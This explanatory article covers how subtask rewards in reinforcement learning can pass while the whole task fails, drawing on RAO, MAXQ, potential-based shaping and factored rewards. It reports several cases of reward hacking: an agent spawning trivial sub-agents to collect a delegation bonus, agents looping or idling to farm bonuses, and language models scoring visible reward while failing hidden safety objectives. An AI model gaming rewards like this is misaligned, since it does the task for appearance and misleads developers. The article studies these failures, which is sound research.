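# Whole-task failures that subtask rewards miss when agents are trained in parts

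## How a long task is split and each part rewarded

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or a judge scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers use it to train agents, which are language models that act over many steps by searching the web, running code or calling other programs. Long tasks make this training hard, so developers often split them into subtasks and score each one separately. An agent can then earn full marks on every subtask and still fail the whole task.

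Take an agent that has to arrange a work trip to Lisbon. It hands the flight to one copy of itself, the hotel to another and a dinner reservation to a third, and then puts the results together. The rule that chooses the agent's actions, here a language model, is its *policy*, and the policy is what training changes. One complete attempt at the trip, with every search and booking on record, is a *rollout*. The *reward* is the score that the training algorithm works from. A score for the finished trip is a *global reward*, and a score that the hotel agent gets for the hotel alone is a *local reward*. (A local reward for reaching some intermediate state, such as "flight booked", is a subgoal reward, which agents can learn to game.)

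Rewards also differ in what the scorer looks at. An *outcome reward* depends on the observed final result, such as whether the traveller reached the meeting on time or the program passed its tests. A *process reward* depends on whether a checker or judge finds each step sensible. The choice between them affects both safety and how fast an agent learns.

### Why developers split the reward

Early in training, an agent almost never completes a long task. *E3-TIR* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools, gives the example of a ten-step task in which the agent gets each step right half the time. Under the simplifying assumption that the steps are independent, the agent completes the whole task about once in a thousand attempts.

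With such low odds of success, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, almost completely stops learning. GRPO runs several rollouts of the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When all of them score zero, none is above average and the reward gives the update no direction. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this an all-fail group in *When Every Rollout Fails*. If one rollout in a thousand succeeded, more than 99% of groups of eight would be all-fail groups.

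*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four training methods on a task that the starting model never solved, and all four ended with zero success. All four did learn to solve a task on which the starting model succeeded about 20% of the time. Two of the methods assigned credit to individual steps, but they estimated each step's value by continuing the task from that step to the end. Because no attempt at the first task succeeded, these two methods had no credit to assign. In this situation, step-by-step credit helps only if it comes from something other than the final result.

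Results are similar in software repair, a more realistic setting. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in public code. Training was stable by the end, but only about 5% of rollouts passed any test, and the average reward fell from 0.196 at step 16 to 0.181 after 146 steps.

A final score also gives little information about where a mistake happened. If the trip fails, the agent may have asked for the wrong things or its copies may have searched badly, but the score is zero either way. *HIPIF* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, cites this problem as its reason for adding rewards for subgoals and for their execution.

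Long rollouts also take a lot of time and computation. One of Hou and colleagues' models averaged 83.7 turns per rollout on their software tasks. In *ROSE*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that rollouts took over 70% of the time when agents trained in two simulated environments. Delegation adds to the resources needed. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) roughly estimates that one rollout uses the sum of what all the sub-agents consume plus what it takes to coordinate them. An algorithm that compares eight rollouts per task needs eight times that amount. Local rewards provide more scores per rollout, but they don't reduce the resources it uses if the whole team still has to run. Training a part without running the rest does reduce them, but then nobody observes how the whole team performs.

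For current agents, a whole task is often easier to judge than its parts. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* that a final answer or a finished program can usually be checked, whereas the subtasks an agent invents along the way rarely come with a known right answer. Somebody has to decide what counts as success for each of them. Some small pieces may still be easier for people to judge, since anyone can check a hotel booking in a minute, while judging a large research project takes an expert days.

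Another way around the shortage of successes is to train on part of a task but score that part by whether the whole task succeeds. In the method of Hou and colleagues, a stronger model writes a few short corrections from some point inside a failed rollout. The model in training then continues from each correction to the end of the task several times, and learns each correction in proportion to how often those attempts succeed. On software tasks the model had initially failed, it came to solve 18.9% with this method, compared with 8.1% under plain GRPO.

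### Recursive Agent Optimization

*Recursive Agent Optimization* (RAO; Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) does use local rewards throughout. It trains a language model to delegate to copies of itself. The agent acts by writing short Python programs, which can call a function that launches a new copy of the same model on a subtask the agent writes. The copy starts with a fresh context window (the limited stretch of text a model can take in at once) and returns a result, which the parent can store, combine with others or pass to the next copy. Copies can launch further copies, up to a fixed depth.

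A rollout therefore forms a tree, called the *execution tree*. The root is the agent with the original task. Each node below it is a copy of the agent with one subtask, and a leaf is a copy that delegated nothing further. The same policy acts at every node, so an update from a leaf also changes the root's behaviour.

Every node needs a success signal, a number between 0 and 1 for how well it did its own task. If an exact check of the subtask exists, a program supplies the number. If not, another language model can act as judge. If there is no signal for the node at all, the success of the root can stand in for it. Gandhi and colleagues then compute the reward of a node with task $X$ as

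$$R(X) = s(X) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|C(X)|}\sum_{c \in C(X)} s(c)$$

where $s$ is the success signal, $C(X)$ is the set of the node's immediate children, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term, the delegation bonus. In words: own success, plus lambda times the success rate of the children. A leaf has no children, so its bonus is zero. The bonus is there for models that hardly delegate at the start and need a push. Where the untrained model already delegated enough, the researchers set $\lambda$ to zero.

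The bonus depends on the rate of successful children because rewarding their number would encourage a parent to launch unnecessary subtasks. With $\lambda$ at 0.4 and a bonus based on the count, a parent that launches ten trivial subtasks earns 4 points from them, compared with 1 point for doing its own job. Gandhi and colleagues ran this variant for 50 training steps. The agent launched more and more sub-agents on easy, unnecessary subtasks, each training step took longer, and the success rate collapsed after step 40. This is *reward hacking*, which means earning high reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. With the rate, the bonus can never exceed $\lambda$, and training stayed stable.

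The rate removes the incentive to delegate a lot, but a parent can still gain by delegating easy subtasks. A single child that solves a trivial subtask earns its parent the full 0.4. Lyu and colleagues, who built their own method on RAO, make the related criticism that a reward for solved subtasks doesn't measure whether they were the right ones to create.

*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes Agent Swarm, a system in which one agent, the orchestrator, directs many sub-agents in parallel. The team trained only the orchestrator and froze the sub-agents, because a final answer can be correct even when some sub-agents worked badly, or wrong even when some worked well. The orchestrator also got extra reward for launching sub-agents and for completed subtasks, but the team reduced the weight of both terms to zero over the course of training. RAO, by contrast, trains the root agent and sub-agents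 together and relies on the local signals to determine how well each agent did.

### What the experiments found

Gandhi and colleagues compared RAO with a single agent that trained on the same tasks without delegation. TextCraft-Synth is an artificial crafting game in which the agent must make an item's ingredients before it can make the item. Oolong-Real consists of questions about very long transcripts of role-playing games. DeepDive consists of research questions that require a chain of web searches.

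| Benchmark | Success signal for subtasks | $\lambda$ | Single agent | RAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft-Synth, 8,000-token window | exact checker | 0 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| TextCraft-Synth, large window | exact checker | 0 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Oolong-Real (average score) | model judge | 0.4 | 0.203 | 0.320 |
| DeepDive (50 questions) | model judge | 0 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

RAO's advantage over the single agent was largest on hard tasks. In the crafting game, both agents trained only on problems of medium difficulty. On the hard ones, RAO reached 88% and the single agent 20%, even with a context window large enough for every task. When the single agent had 25 tries at each hard problem and got credit if any of them worked, it still reached only 48%. On an easy email search task, the two kinds of agent scored about the same. RAO was 2.5 times faster than the single agent on hard crafting problems,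 where copies could work in parallel, but about 18 times slower on DeepDive, where each search depended on the one before.

Lyu and colleagues retrained RAO as a baseline for their own method, using a version of the crafting game with a fourth, extreme difficulty level. RAO averaged 68.9%, about twice the 33.1% of their best single agent, so its advantage does not depend on one group's setup.

These comparisons, though, mix the effect of being able to delegate with the effect of local rewards. An ablation (a run with one ingredient changed) separates them. Gandhi and colleagues replaced every sub-agent's own reward with the root's, which is the stand-in signal described above. Success on crafting problems after 100 training steps fell from 0.89 to 0.79. It fell from 0.75 to 0.61 when they also left out a correction that gives each level of the tree the same total weight in the update, however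 many copies work there. So tying every part directly to the result of the whole lowered success, at least on one benchmark with an exact checker for each piece.

### A failed whole with fully rewarded parts

In the Lisbon example, the flight agent finds a cheap flight that lands at 23:50. The hotel agent finds a good room within budget, but in a small hotel whose front desk closes at 22:00. The dinner reservation is fine. Each copy followed its instructions and passes its own check, but the traveller can't check in and has nowhere to sleep that night.

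With $\lambda = 0.4$, the root earns nothing for its own task and the full bonus for its children, so its reward is $0 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$. Each of the three leaves earns 1. If the trip had worked out, the root would have earned 1.4, and each leaf would still have earned 1.

These are rewards, and what moves the policy is the *advantage*, the reward minus a point of comparison. If the advantage is positive, training makes the behaviour more likely; if it is negative, less likely. For any node in one of $n$ rollouts of the same task, Gandhi and colleagues use

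$$A = R - \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_{n-1}}{n-1}$$

where $R$ is the node's own reward and $r_1$ to $r_{n-1}$ are the rewards that the roots of the *other* rollouts earned, so the point of comparison is the average of those. Their experiments used groups of eight. Suppose that every sub-agent in every rollout passes its check, so that a failed root earns 0.4 and a successful one 1.4. For the failed trip the formula then gives:

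| Successful roots among the other seven | Average of their rewards | Advantage of the failed root | Advantage of each leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.00 | +0.60 |
| 3 | 0.83 | −0.43 | +0.17 |
| 4 | 0.97 | −0.57 | +0.03 |
| 5 | 1.11 | −0.71 | −0.11 |
| 7 | 1.40 | −1.00 | −0.40 |

As long as the other rollouts average less than 1, training reinforces what the leaf did, even though the whole task failed. The average is usually that low early in training, when successes are rare and local rewards are most wanted. In the top row, the root isn't corrected either, so the failed trip only reinforces booking flights and hotels the same way.

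The failure does not affect the leaf's advantage in the reversal further down the table either. If this trip had succeeded and the other seven rollouts had stayed the same, the leaf's advantage would be identical, because the calculation does not use the result of the leaf's own tree. Gandhi and colleagues prove in an appendix that subtracting the average does not change the expected update, so in expectation the update from a leaf depends only on its own reward.

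The delegation bonus does not cause this. With $\lambda = 0$, as in the crafting and web research runs, a failed root earns 0, a successful one earns 1, and the leaf's advantage is the share of the other rollouts that failed. That advantage is positive unless all the other rollouts succeeded.

Often this is what a developer wants. If the hotel agent did its job well and the root then mixed up the dates, the hotel agent deserves its reward, and withholding it would discourage good work. Lyu and colleagues, whose method has the same property, describe it neutrally, saying that a node can earn positive credit "even if the complete tree fails". But the formula treats the agent that made the Lisbon booking the same way, even though that booking is part of the reason the trip failed.

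The problem to explain is how parts can pass their own checks, and learn to pass them more reliably, while the whole task fails because of what they did. Gandhi and colleagues do not report this as a failure of RAO. Their evaluations score the root's task, and the trained agents improved on it. They note that the subtasks in their experiments mostly resembled smaller versions of the parent task. That makes this failure less likely, because the parent can usually use an ingredient made to order. A hotel room, however, can meet every condition in the order and still be useless to someone who lands at midnight.

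## Subgoal rewards that ignore what comes next

In the Lisbon example, the hotel agent's check gave every acceptable room the same score, whatever the traveller had to do next. A simpler form of this problem appears in *hierarchical reinforcement learning*, where a programmer divides a task into subtasks and an algorithm learns to carry out each one.

### Two standards for a divided task

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) describes a method in which the programmer specifies the condition that ends each subtask and a score, called the *pseudo-reward*, for each state in which it can end. The pseudo-reward is used only for training. While a subtask runs, the algorithm looks for the actions that maximise the task's ordinary rewards plus the pseudo-reward at the end.

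Any such division restricts what the agent can learn. For example, a simulated taxi whose current subtask is to drive somewhere can't pick up a passenger on the way. So the best policy the division allows may be worse than the best policy overall. Dietterich calls a policy *hierarchically optimal* if it earns the highest total reward among policies consistent with the division.

MAXQ has a weaker goal, a *recursively optimal* policy, in which each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask's own reward, given what the subtasks below it have learned. This definition takes the whole task into account only through the rewards that the programmer wrote for the subtasks.

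Dietterich proves that his algorithm converges to a recursively optimal policy. He settles for this kind of optimality because it lets an algorithm solve each subtask without knowing the context in which the agent will use the solution. The agent can then reuse the solution elsewhere and ignore much of the world while carrying it out. Developers who train one hotel-booking agent for every kind of trip want the same benefits.

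### Leaving by the wrong door

Dietterich shows the difference with a two-room maze. A robot starts in the left room and has to reach a goal in the right room. Two doors connect the rooms, and the goal is closer to the upper one. The robot can move north, south or east, and each move earns a reward of −1.

The programmer defines one subtask for leaving the left room and another for reaching the goal. Either exit gets the robot out of the room, so both have a pseudo-reward of 0. But the robot's total reward for the rest of the journey is −2 from the upper exit and −6 from the lower one, so the exits aren't equally good.

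Suppose the robot stands four moves from the upper exit and two from the lower one:

| Exit | Reward for leaving, both exits scored 0 | Value of the rest of the journey | Total for the whole journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | −4 | −2 | −6 |
| Lower | −2 | −6 | −8 |

The robot learns to leave by the lower door, because −2 is better than −4, and the journey takes 8 moves when it could have taken 6. The policy is recursively optimal, since the robot takes the shortest way out of the first room and the shortest way to the goal in the second. It isn't hierarchically optimal, because the same two subtasks also allow the shorter route through the upper door. The robot makes this mistake wherever the lower exit is closer by fewer than four moves. More training won't help, because the robot already does what the subtask rewards.

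Setting the pseudo-rewards to −2 and −6 fixes the problem. The totals inside the first subtask then equal the totals for the whole journey, −6 and −8, so the robot heads for the upper door. Dietterich notes that with the right values at every exit, a recursively optimal policy is also hierarchically optimal, as long as all of the robot's basic moves are available within the subtask.

The problem doesn't arise if a subtask can only end in one state. Earlier researchers had mostly studied subtasks of that kind, and Dietterich thinks this is why they hadn't noticed it. But a subtask that seems to have one end state can have many. *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition* (Marthi, Russell and Andre, 2006) gives the example of a taxi driving to a passenger. If fuel is ignored, the taxi always ends in the same state, at the passenger's corner, so its route doesn't affect what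 follows. If the taxi has a fuel tank, the route also determines how much fuel is left on arrival. Similarly, the checklist item "hotel booked" covers both hotels with a night porter and hotels that lock up at 22:00.

### Why exit values are hard to know

In the maze, a programmer can find the exit values by counting squares. But in general, the value of an exit depends on everything that happens afterwards, including how well the agent performs later subtasks it is still learning.

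Marthi and colleagues divide the expected reward of a choice into the reward while the chosen action runs, the reward from then until the subtask ends, and the reward after that. The first two are local and often depend on only a few facts. The third can depend on almost everything in the environment, in which case the number of values to learn grows exponentially with the number of variables. MAXQ leaves out this third reward, apart from whatever the programmer supplies as a pseudo-reward.

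The researchers measured the effect of this omission in a simulated taxi business on a six-by-six grid. The taxi chooses which of two passengers to serve, generous passengers pay more, and every time step costs money. The recursively optimal learner was too willing to take generous passengers to remote places because it ignored where the taxi would be after the ride. But its final policy was only slightly worse than the best one, so ignoring the value of the state where a subtask ends doesn't always cause a serious failure.

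An algorithm can also learn the exit values. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin that starts by guessing them, solves the subtasks, calculates what the exits are worth under the resulting policy, and repeats. The method reaches a hierarchically optimal policy, but it has to solve the whole set of subtasks repeatedly, which is not always faster than solving the undivided task.

Dietterich himself used a simpler rule, which gave acceptable endings a pseudo-reward of 0 and all others a large penalty, such as −100. This worked very well on his test problems, but it is essentially a pass/fail check, so it can't rank one acceptable ending above another.

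Marthi and colleagues propose that the parent task pass the subtask its estimate of how much each ending is worth. The subtask then only has to learn which endings its choices lead to. The relevant facts are those that affect the parent task and that the subtask can change, usually a much shorter list than everything in the environment. In the Lisbon example, once the root has the flight's 23:50 landing time, it would have to send the hotel agent a value for late check-in.

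*Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026) trains language-model agents to play Freeciv, an open-source game in which players build empires over hundreds of turns. A decision that looks good on the game's scoreboard can leave the player worse off later, which the paper calls a scoreboard trap. The researchers save a position, try different decisions from it, and play on to see what happens. They use these replays to train a reward that estimates how a decision will turn out.

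On pairs of decisions that contained a trap, this reward was 1.3 to 2.0 times as accurate as off-the-shelf language models. Agents that trained on it in the middle of the game, where traps are common, gained 8.94 points on average. That was 77% more than the gain from training on the end-of-game result, the next best reward. A good estimate of later value can thus be more useful for training than the final outcome, but getting one this way requires an environment that researchers can save and replay.

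### Two subtasks that undo each other

A badly chosen end condition can cause worse trouble than a detour. In Dietterich's second version of the maze, the robot can also move west, and the right room's subtask ends when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. Ending the subtask on leaving seems natural because the left room's subtask also ends that way.

In the right room, the robot now learns to go to whichever is nearest: the goal, the upper door or the lower door. It has just come in through a door, so that door is usually the nearest. It goes back to the left room, where the other subtask sends it out again. Unless it starts from one of the few squares near the goal, the robot goes back and forth forever, and both subtasks end successfully every time. The root can't prevent this because it can only choose between these two subtasks.

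The fix is to count the right-hand subtask as successful only if the robot reaches the goal. Dietterich found such mistakes easy to make in his own experiments and warns that they can be hard to avoid in more complex tasks.

### Bonuses that an agent can collect again

The robot in the maze gains nothing by going in circles, since every move reduces its total reward by 1. But if it can collect a subgoal reward repeatedly, circling increases that total.

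Suppose an agent gets 1 point each time it reaches a subgoal and loses 0.1 for each step, and a four-step loop leads back to the subgoal. In 100 steps, the agent can go round the loop 25 times and earn $25 \times 1 - 100 \times 0.1 = 15$. If it goes straight to the end of the task instead, it finishes in 10 steps, gets a reward of 10, and earns $10 - 10 \times 0.1 = 9$, which is less than it earns by looping and never finishing.

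Each lap brings a net reward of 0.6, so looping overtakes finishing after 15 laps, or 60 steps. With a time limit of 40 steps, finishing would still be better. A bonus that is harmless on a short task can therefore cause failure on a longer one.

In this example, the agent earns the most by delaying. If it can finish in ten steps from the subgoal, it can loop for 88 steps, then finish, and earn $13.2 + 9 = 22.2$. A designer who looked only at success rates would not notice the delay. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) likewise warns that per-step bonuses can favour longer runs and late endings.

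Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested a repeatable bonus on an agent in a nine-by-nine grid world. The agent had to find the only gap in a line of walls or lava and then reach a goal on the other side. The bonus rewarded each step that reduced the agent's straight-line distance to the goal, and there was no penalty for moving away. The agent could step back and forth between two squares and collect the bonus each time it moved forward. Doing this forever earned about 2 points after discounting, while the task's reward for reaching the goal was at most 1.

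None of the 20 agents with this bonus learned either task. In the final tests, they went in loops in almost every attempt. Without any bonus, all ten agents learned the version with walls, so the bonus prevented agents from learning a task they would otherwise have learned.

### Bonuses that cancel around a loop

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that doesn't reward loops. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, which usually gets higher as the agent gets closer to the goal. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the following bonus in addition to the task's own reward:

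$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, usually slightly below 1, reduces a reward's weight for every step the agent waits for it. Adding bonuses of this form is called *potential-based shaping*. The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses when it moves back.

In the loop example, if the subgoal has a potential of 1 and every other state has a potential of 0, with $\gamma = 1$ to keep the arithmetic simple, the agent gains 1 point when it reaches the subgoal and loses 1 point when it leaves. A full lap then brings no net bonus and still loses 0.4 points, so 100 steps of looping now earn −10, while finishing still earns 9.

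The same thing happens with any loop and any potential. For a loop through states A, B, C and D, the bonuses add up to

$$[\Phi(B)-\Phi(A)] + [\Phi(C)-\Phi(B)] + [\Phi(D)-\Phi(C)] + [\Phi(A)-\Phi(D)] = 0$$

because every potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus. With discounting, the potentials in the middle of a path cancel too. The total over a path of $T$ steps is

$$F(s_0,s_1) + \gamma F(s_1,s_2) + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} F(s_{T-1},s_T) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

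so it depends only on where the path begins, where it ends and how long it is. For a loop of $L$ steps this is $(\gamma^L - 1)\Phi(s_0)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a lap that starts at the subgoal brings about −0.04. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, single steps around a loop can still bring a positive bonus. It is only the total that cancels.

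Ng and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses. They also proved that, without more knowledge of the task, no other bonus for moving between states is guaranteed to do so. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number also leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Several known bugs in earlier reward designs came from bonuses that were not potential-based.

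### What the theorem does not guarantee

Potential-based shaping solves the problem of loops, but it doesn't help the robot in the maze choose the right door. To preserve the optimal policy, the designer normally has to set the potential to 0 wherever a run ends. If the robot trains only on leaving the left room, its run ends at a door. The total bonus is then the same for both doors, and the robot still takes the nearer one. The designer could give the doors different potentials at the end of the run, but these would act as pseudo-rewards, and the designer would again need to know the exit values.

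Time limits are another complication because they can cut a run short in a state whose potential isn't 0. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) shows that the agent then keeps a bonus of $\gamma^H\Phi(s_H)$, where $H$ is the time limit and $s_H$ is the last state. This bonus depends on what the agent did, so it can change which policy is best. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiment, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a limit of 324 steps, only about 4% of the final potential remained. Without discounting, the agent would keep all of it and could gain by waiting in a high-potential state until time runs out.

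The theorem also says nothing about how fast an agent learns. A bad potential can slow learning by any amount, according to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), because it can lead the agent away from the places it needs to explore. Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared several bonuses, with ten training runs for each:

| Bonus | Final success, walls | Final success, lava | Early training attempts that ended in lava |
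|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76% | 22.5% |
| Repeatable bonus for progress | 0% | 0% | 7.7% |
| Potential from straight-line distance | 97% | 61% | 53.3% |
| Potential from shortest open path | 98% | 93% | 28.9% |

The potential based on the shortest open path helped with lava, where agents otherwise had trouble finding the gap. The one based on straight-line distance didn't clearly help, and it more than doubled early deaths. The potentials in this experiment were negative until the run ended and then became 0, even if the run ended in lava. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava therefore earned a bonus of about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Falling into lava was never the best policy, because a successful run earned the same total bonus plus the task's reward. But the large immediate bonus can still attract an agent that has barely started to learn.

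When Khabibullaev and Dandekar gave the agents a smaller field of view, the agents never learned the version with walls in three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential. In those three runs they got stuck in loops, which didn't happen in any of the ten runs without a bonus. The researchers suspected a small bonus that agents received even for standing still, but two of ten runs still failed after they reversed its sign, and the cause remains unknown.

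Potential-based shaping has no effect with GRPO, the algorithm that compares the total scores of several rollouts, if the potential is 0 at the end. All rollouts in a group start from the same state, so they all receive the same total bonus, $-\Phi(s_0)$, which GRPO cancels when it subtracts the group's average. A group in which every rollout fails would therefore still provide nothing to learn from. The bonuses can only help an algorithm that gives credit to individual steps.

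### How many subtask rewards are too many

A simpler way to prevent loops is to reward each subtask only once, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* notes that this can still change which runs score best. Suppose a task has 14 subtasks worth 0.3 each, and finishing the task is worth 2. An agent that completes 13 subtasks but never finishes the task earns 3.9, while an agent that takes a shortcut and finishes after only four subtasks earns 3.2.

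*StructRL* (Yin, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested one-time subtask rewards on models that control robots. For each of 16 simulated kitchen tasks, such as packing a lunch, a language model proposed subtasks and their required order. A program then checked the simulator to detect when the robot completed each subtask. Closing the lunchbox counted only after the food was inside, and faster completion earned a larger reward. A robot working at the pace of the human demonstrations got about 0.3 per subtask, and finishing the whole task was worth 2.

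The researchers trained a separate policy for each of eight levels of detail:

| Average number of rewarded subtasks per task | Whole tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.2% |
| 1 | 45.9% |
| 2.4 | 49.1% |
| 5 | 50.4% |
| 10 | 46.6% |
| 14 | 44.1% |
| 29 | 43.6% |
| 52 | 37.6% |

A few subtask rewards helped a lot, but the robot did worse with 52 than with none. With five per task, the subtasks were recognisable steps, such as grasping the chicken or putting it in the bowl. With 52, most were tiny movements, such as bringing the gripper a little closer to the chicken or starting to close its fingers.

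Adding subtasks also increases the total reward that the robot can earn without finishing. At the pace of the demonstrations, the robot earns about 1.5 points from five subtasks, 4.2 from 14 and 15.6 from 52, but always 2 for finishing. Yin and colleagues tested whether this total matters by capping it at the total for 14 subtasks without changing the subtasks. Success rose from 44.1% to 47.7%, which closed more than half of the gap to the best level.

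Another experiment kept five subtasks per task but gave almost all of the rewards slightly earlier. For example, the robot got its reward partway through grasping a straw, before it had a firm hold. Success fell from 50.4% to 47.4%. As in the maze, but on a smaller scale, the robot was rewarded for a movement before it was clear whether the movement had worked.

These two experiments separate causes that the table combines. The researchers tested the cap only at 14 subtasks, so it isn't clear how much of the drop at 52 subtasks the cap would have prevented. They evaluated each trained policy three times in these experiments, which doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

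As a side effect of these rewards, some robots collected them and then stood idle until time ran out. Larger rewards for faster work discourage a robot from delaying its next subtask, but they don't remove the rewards it has already earned. The idle robots could still have earned more reward by finishing the task, but training had not taught them to do so.

### Language-model agents

Developers use similar rewards to train language-model agents. The method in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) detects milestones from changes in the environment, such as when an agent picks up an object in a simulated household or opens a page closer to the right product in an online shop. An agent can put an object down and pick it up again, so a designer who rewards such events has to record which ones have already been rewarded.

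For tasks without such clear events, *CM2* (2026) uses checklists. A language model writes yes-or-no items for what should happen at each turn of a recorded conversation in which an assistant uses tools. Another model then judges whether the agent in training satisfies them. Like Dietterich's pass/fail rule, a yes-or-no item gives the same score to every result that passes, even if some cause problems later.

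In the clearest documented case of a language-model agent gaming subtask rewards in training, Gandhi and colleagues tried a count-based delegation bonus, which led their agent to launch more and more trivial subtasks. Other evidence is less direct. *SpecBench* (2026) measures how far coding agents' scores overstate the quality of the programs they write, a gap that grew with the size of the program. An agent can score well by getting individual features right, or by using shortcuts for them, without building the common structure that the features need to work together. But *SpecBench* measures finished agents, so it doesn't show that training on separate parts caused the problem.

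*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes training. The researchers converted a set of small grid worlds for testing AI safety into text so that language models could act in them. The agent sees one reward, while a hidden reward measures whether it also meets a safety objective. Even without special training, leading models often earned a high visible reward but failed the hidden objective.

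Reinforcement learning did not fix this. The models were already competent enough to find a profitable strategy quickly, and they settled on it before ever trying the safe one. This happened with models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers tried giving more precise credit to individual actions, prompting the models to explore, showing them more of their history and encouraging more varied behaviour, but none solved the problem.

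## When a gain for one part is a gain for the whole

When the robot in the maze takes the nearer door, its local reward goes up but its whole journey gets longer. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, give a test that designers can use to check in advance whether a local reward allows this. They studied large groups of learning programs with little central control, such as the routers that forward data through a network, and wanted to know which rewards for the members would produce a good result for the group.

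A local reward is *factored* if any change by one part that raises its local reward does not lower the global reward, as long as the other parts stay the same. Wolpert and Tumer's formal definition is a little stricter. Let $z$ describe what all the parts do, and let $z'$ differ from $z$ only in what part $i$ does. Then the local reward $g_i$ is factored with respect to the global reward $G$ if

$$\text{sign}\,[g_i(z) - g_i(z')] = \text{sign}\,[G(z) - G(z')]$$

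for every such pair. The local reward has to rise when the global reward rises, fall when it falls and stay the same when it stays the same. The hotel agent's check in the Lisbon example fails this test. If the agent swaps a hotel with a night porter for one that locks up at 22:00, its local reward stays at 1 while the global reward falls from 1 to 0.

It is not enough to require that any change that makes every part better off also makes the whole better off. Local rewards that add up to the global reward always meet this condition, but Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) point out in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* that such rewards can still lead a group to its worst possible result. In rush-hour traffic, for example, if the global reward is the sum of how quickly all the drivers get home, anything that helps every driver raises the total. Yet each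 driver picks the route that is fastest for that driver alone, and together they cause a jam. A learning part may make changes that don't benefit every part, so factoredness is defined by what happens when one part changes by itself.

### Three agents and two sources

Suppose three research agents must each consult one of two sources, A or B. An agent earns a local reward of 11 for a report on A and 10 for a report on B, perhaps because A is easier to summarise. The global reward is 10 for each distinct source that the group covers. Two agents have picked A, and the third has yet to choose.

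| Third agent's choice | Local reward | Team reward | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 20 − 10 = 10 |

With the local reward, the third agent earns more by choosing A, although the group then covers only one source. The *team reward* gives every agent the global reward, so the third agent earns 10 more by choosing B. The *difference reward* is the global reward minus what it would have been with one part removed or replaced by a default. Without the third agent, the group would have earned 10 from source A, so the third agent's difference reward is 0 for choosing A and 10 for choosing B.

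If all three agents train on their local rewards, they all learn to pick A. Each then earns 11, the most any agent can earn, but the group earns half of what it could have.

A reward can also be factored in some situations and not in others. Agogino and Tumer (2005), in *Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains*, measure this with the *degree of factoredness*:

$$F_{g_i}(z) = \frac{\sum_{z'} u\big[(g_i(z) - g_i(z'))\,(G(z) - G(z'))\big]}{\sum_{z'} 1}$$

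$z'$ again differs from $z$ only in what part $i$ does, and $u$ is 1 if the product inside the brackets is positive and 0 otherwise. The product is positive if both rewards rise or both fall. The formula therefore gives the share of one-agent changes in which the local and global rewards move in the same direction.

In the source example, switching from B to A always raises an agent's local reward by 1. The effect on the global reward depends on the other two agents:

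| The other two agents | Change in local reward | Change in global reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both on A | +1 | −10 |
| One on A, one on B | +1 | 0 |
| One on B, one on A | +1 | 0 |
| Both on B | +1 | +10 |

The rewards move together in one case out of four, so the local reward's average degree of factoredness is 25%. Because the formula counts ties as failures, the team reward would score only 50%, though Agogino and Tumer treat it as fully factored by definition. If we leave out the ties, the team reward scores 100% and the local reward 50%. So when a change affects the group, the local reward is no better than chance at showing whether it helps or hurts.

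### Rewards that an agent can learn from

If the team reward is always factored, it isn't obvious why anyone would use something else. The trouble is that in a large group, one agent's actions barely show up in it. *Learnability* describes how far a part's reward depends on its own actions and not on those of the other parts. Agogino and Tumer compare two changes from the same starting point:

$$L = \frac{|\text{change in } g_i \text{ when part } i \text{ acts differently}|}{|\text{change in } g_i \text{ when the other parts act differently}|}$$

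The numerator is the signal that part $i$ needs for learning, and the denominator is the noise from everyone else.

In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer compare this to stock options. Options give employees a reason to help the company, but they usually work better in small companies than in large ones, where an employee can hardly tell how their own work affects the share price.

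The local reward in the source example has perfect learnability because nothing the other agents do can change it. For the same reason, it can't be factored. A reward that depends only on the third agent's choice has to rank A and B the same way every time, but when the other two agents are both on one, the group needs the third on the other. Whatever numbers the designer picks, the reward is wrong in at least one of these situations.

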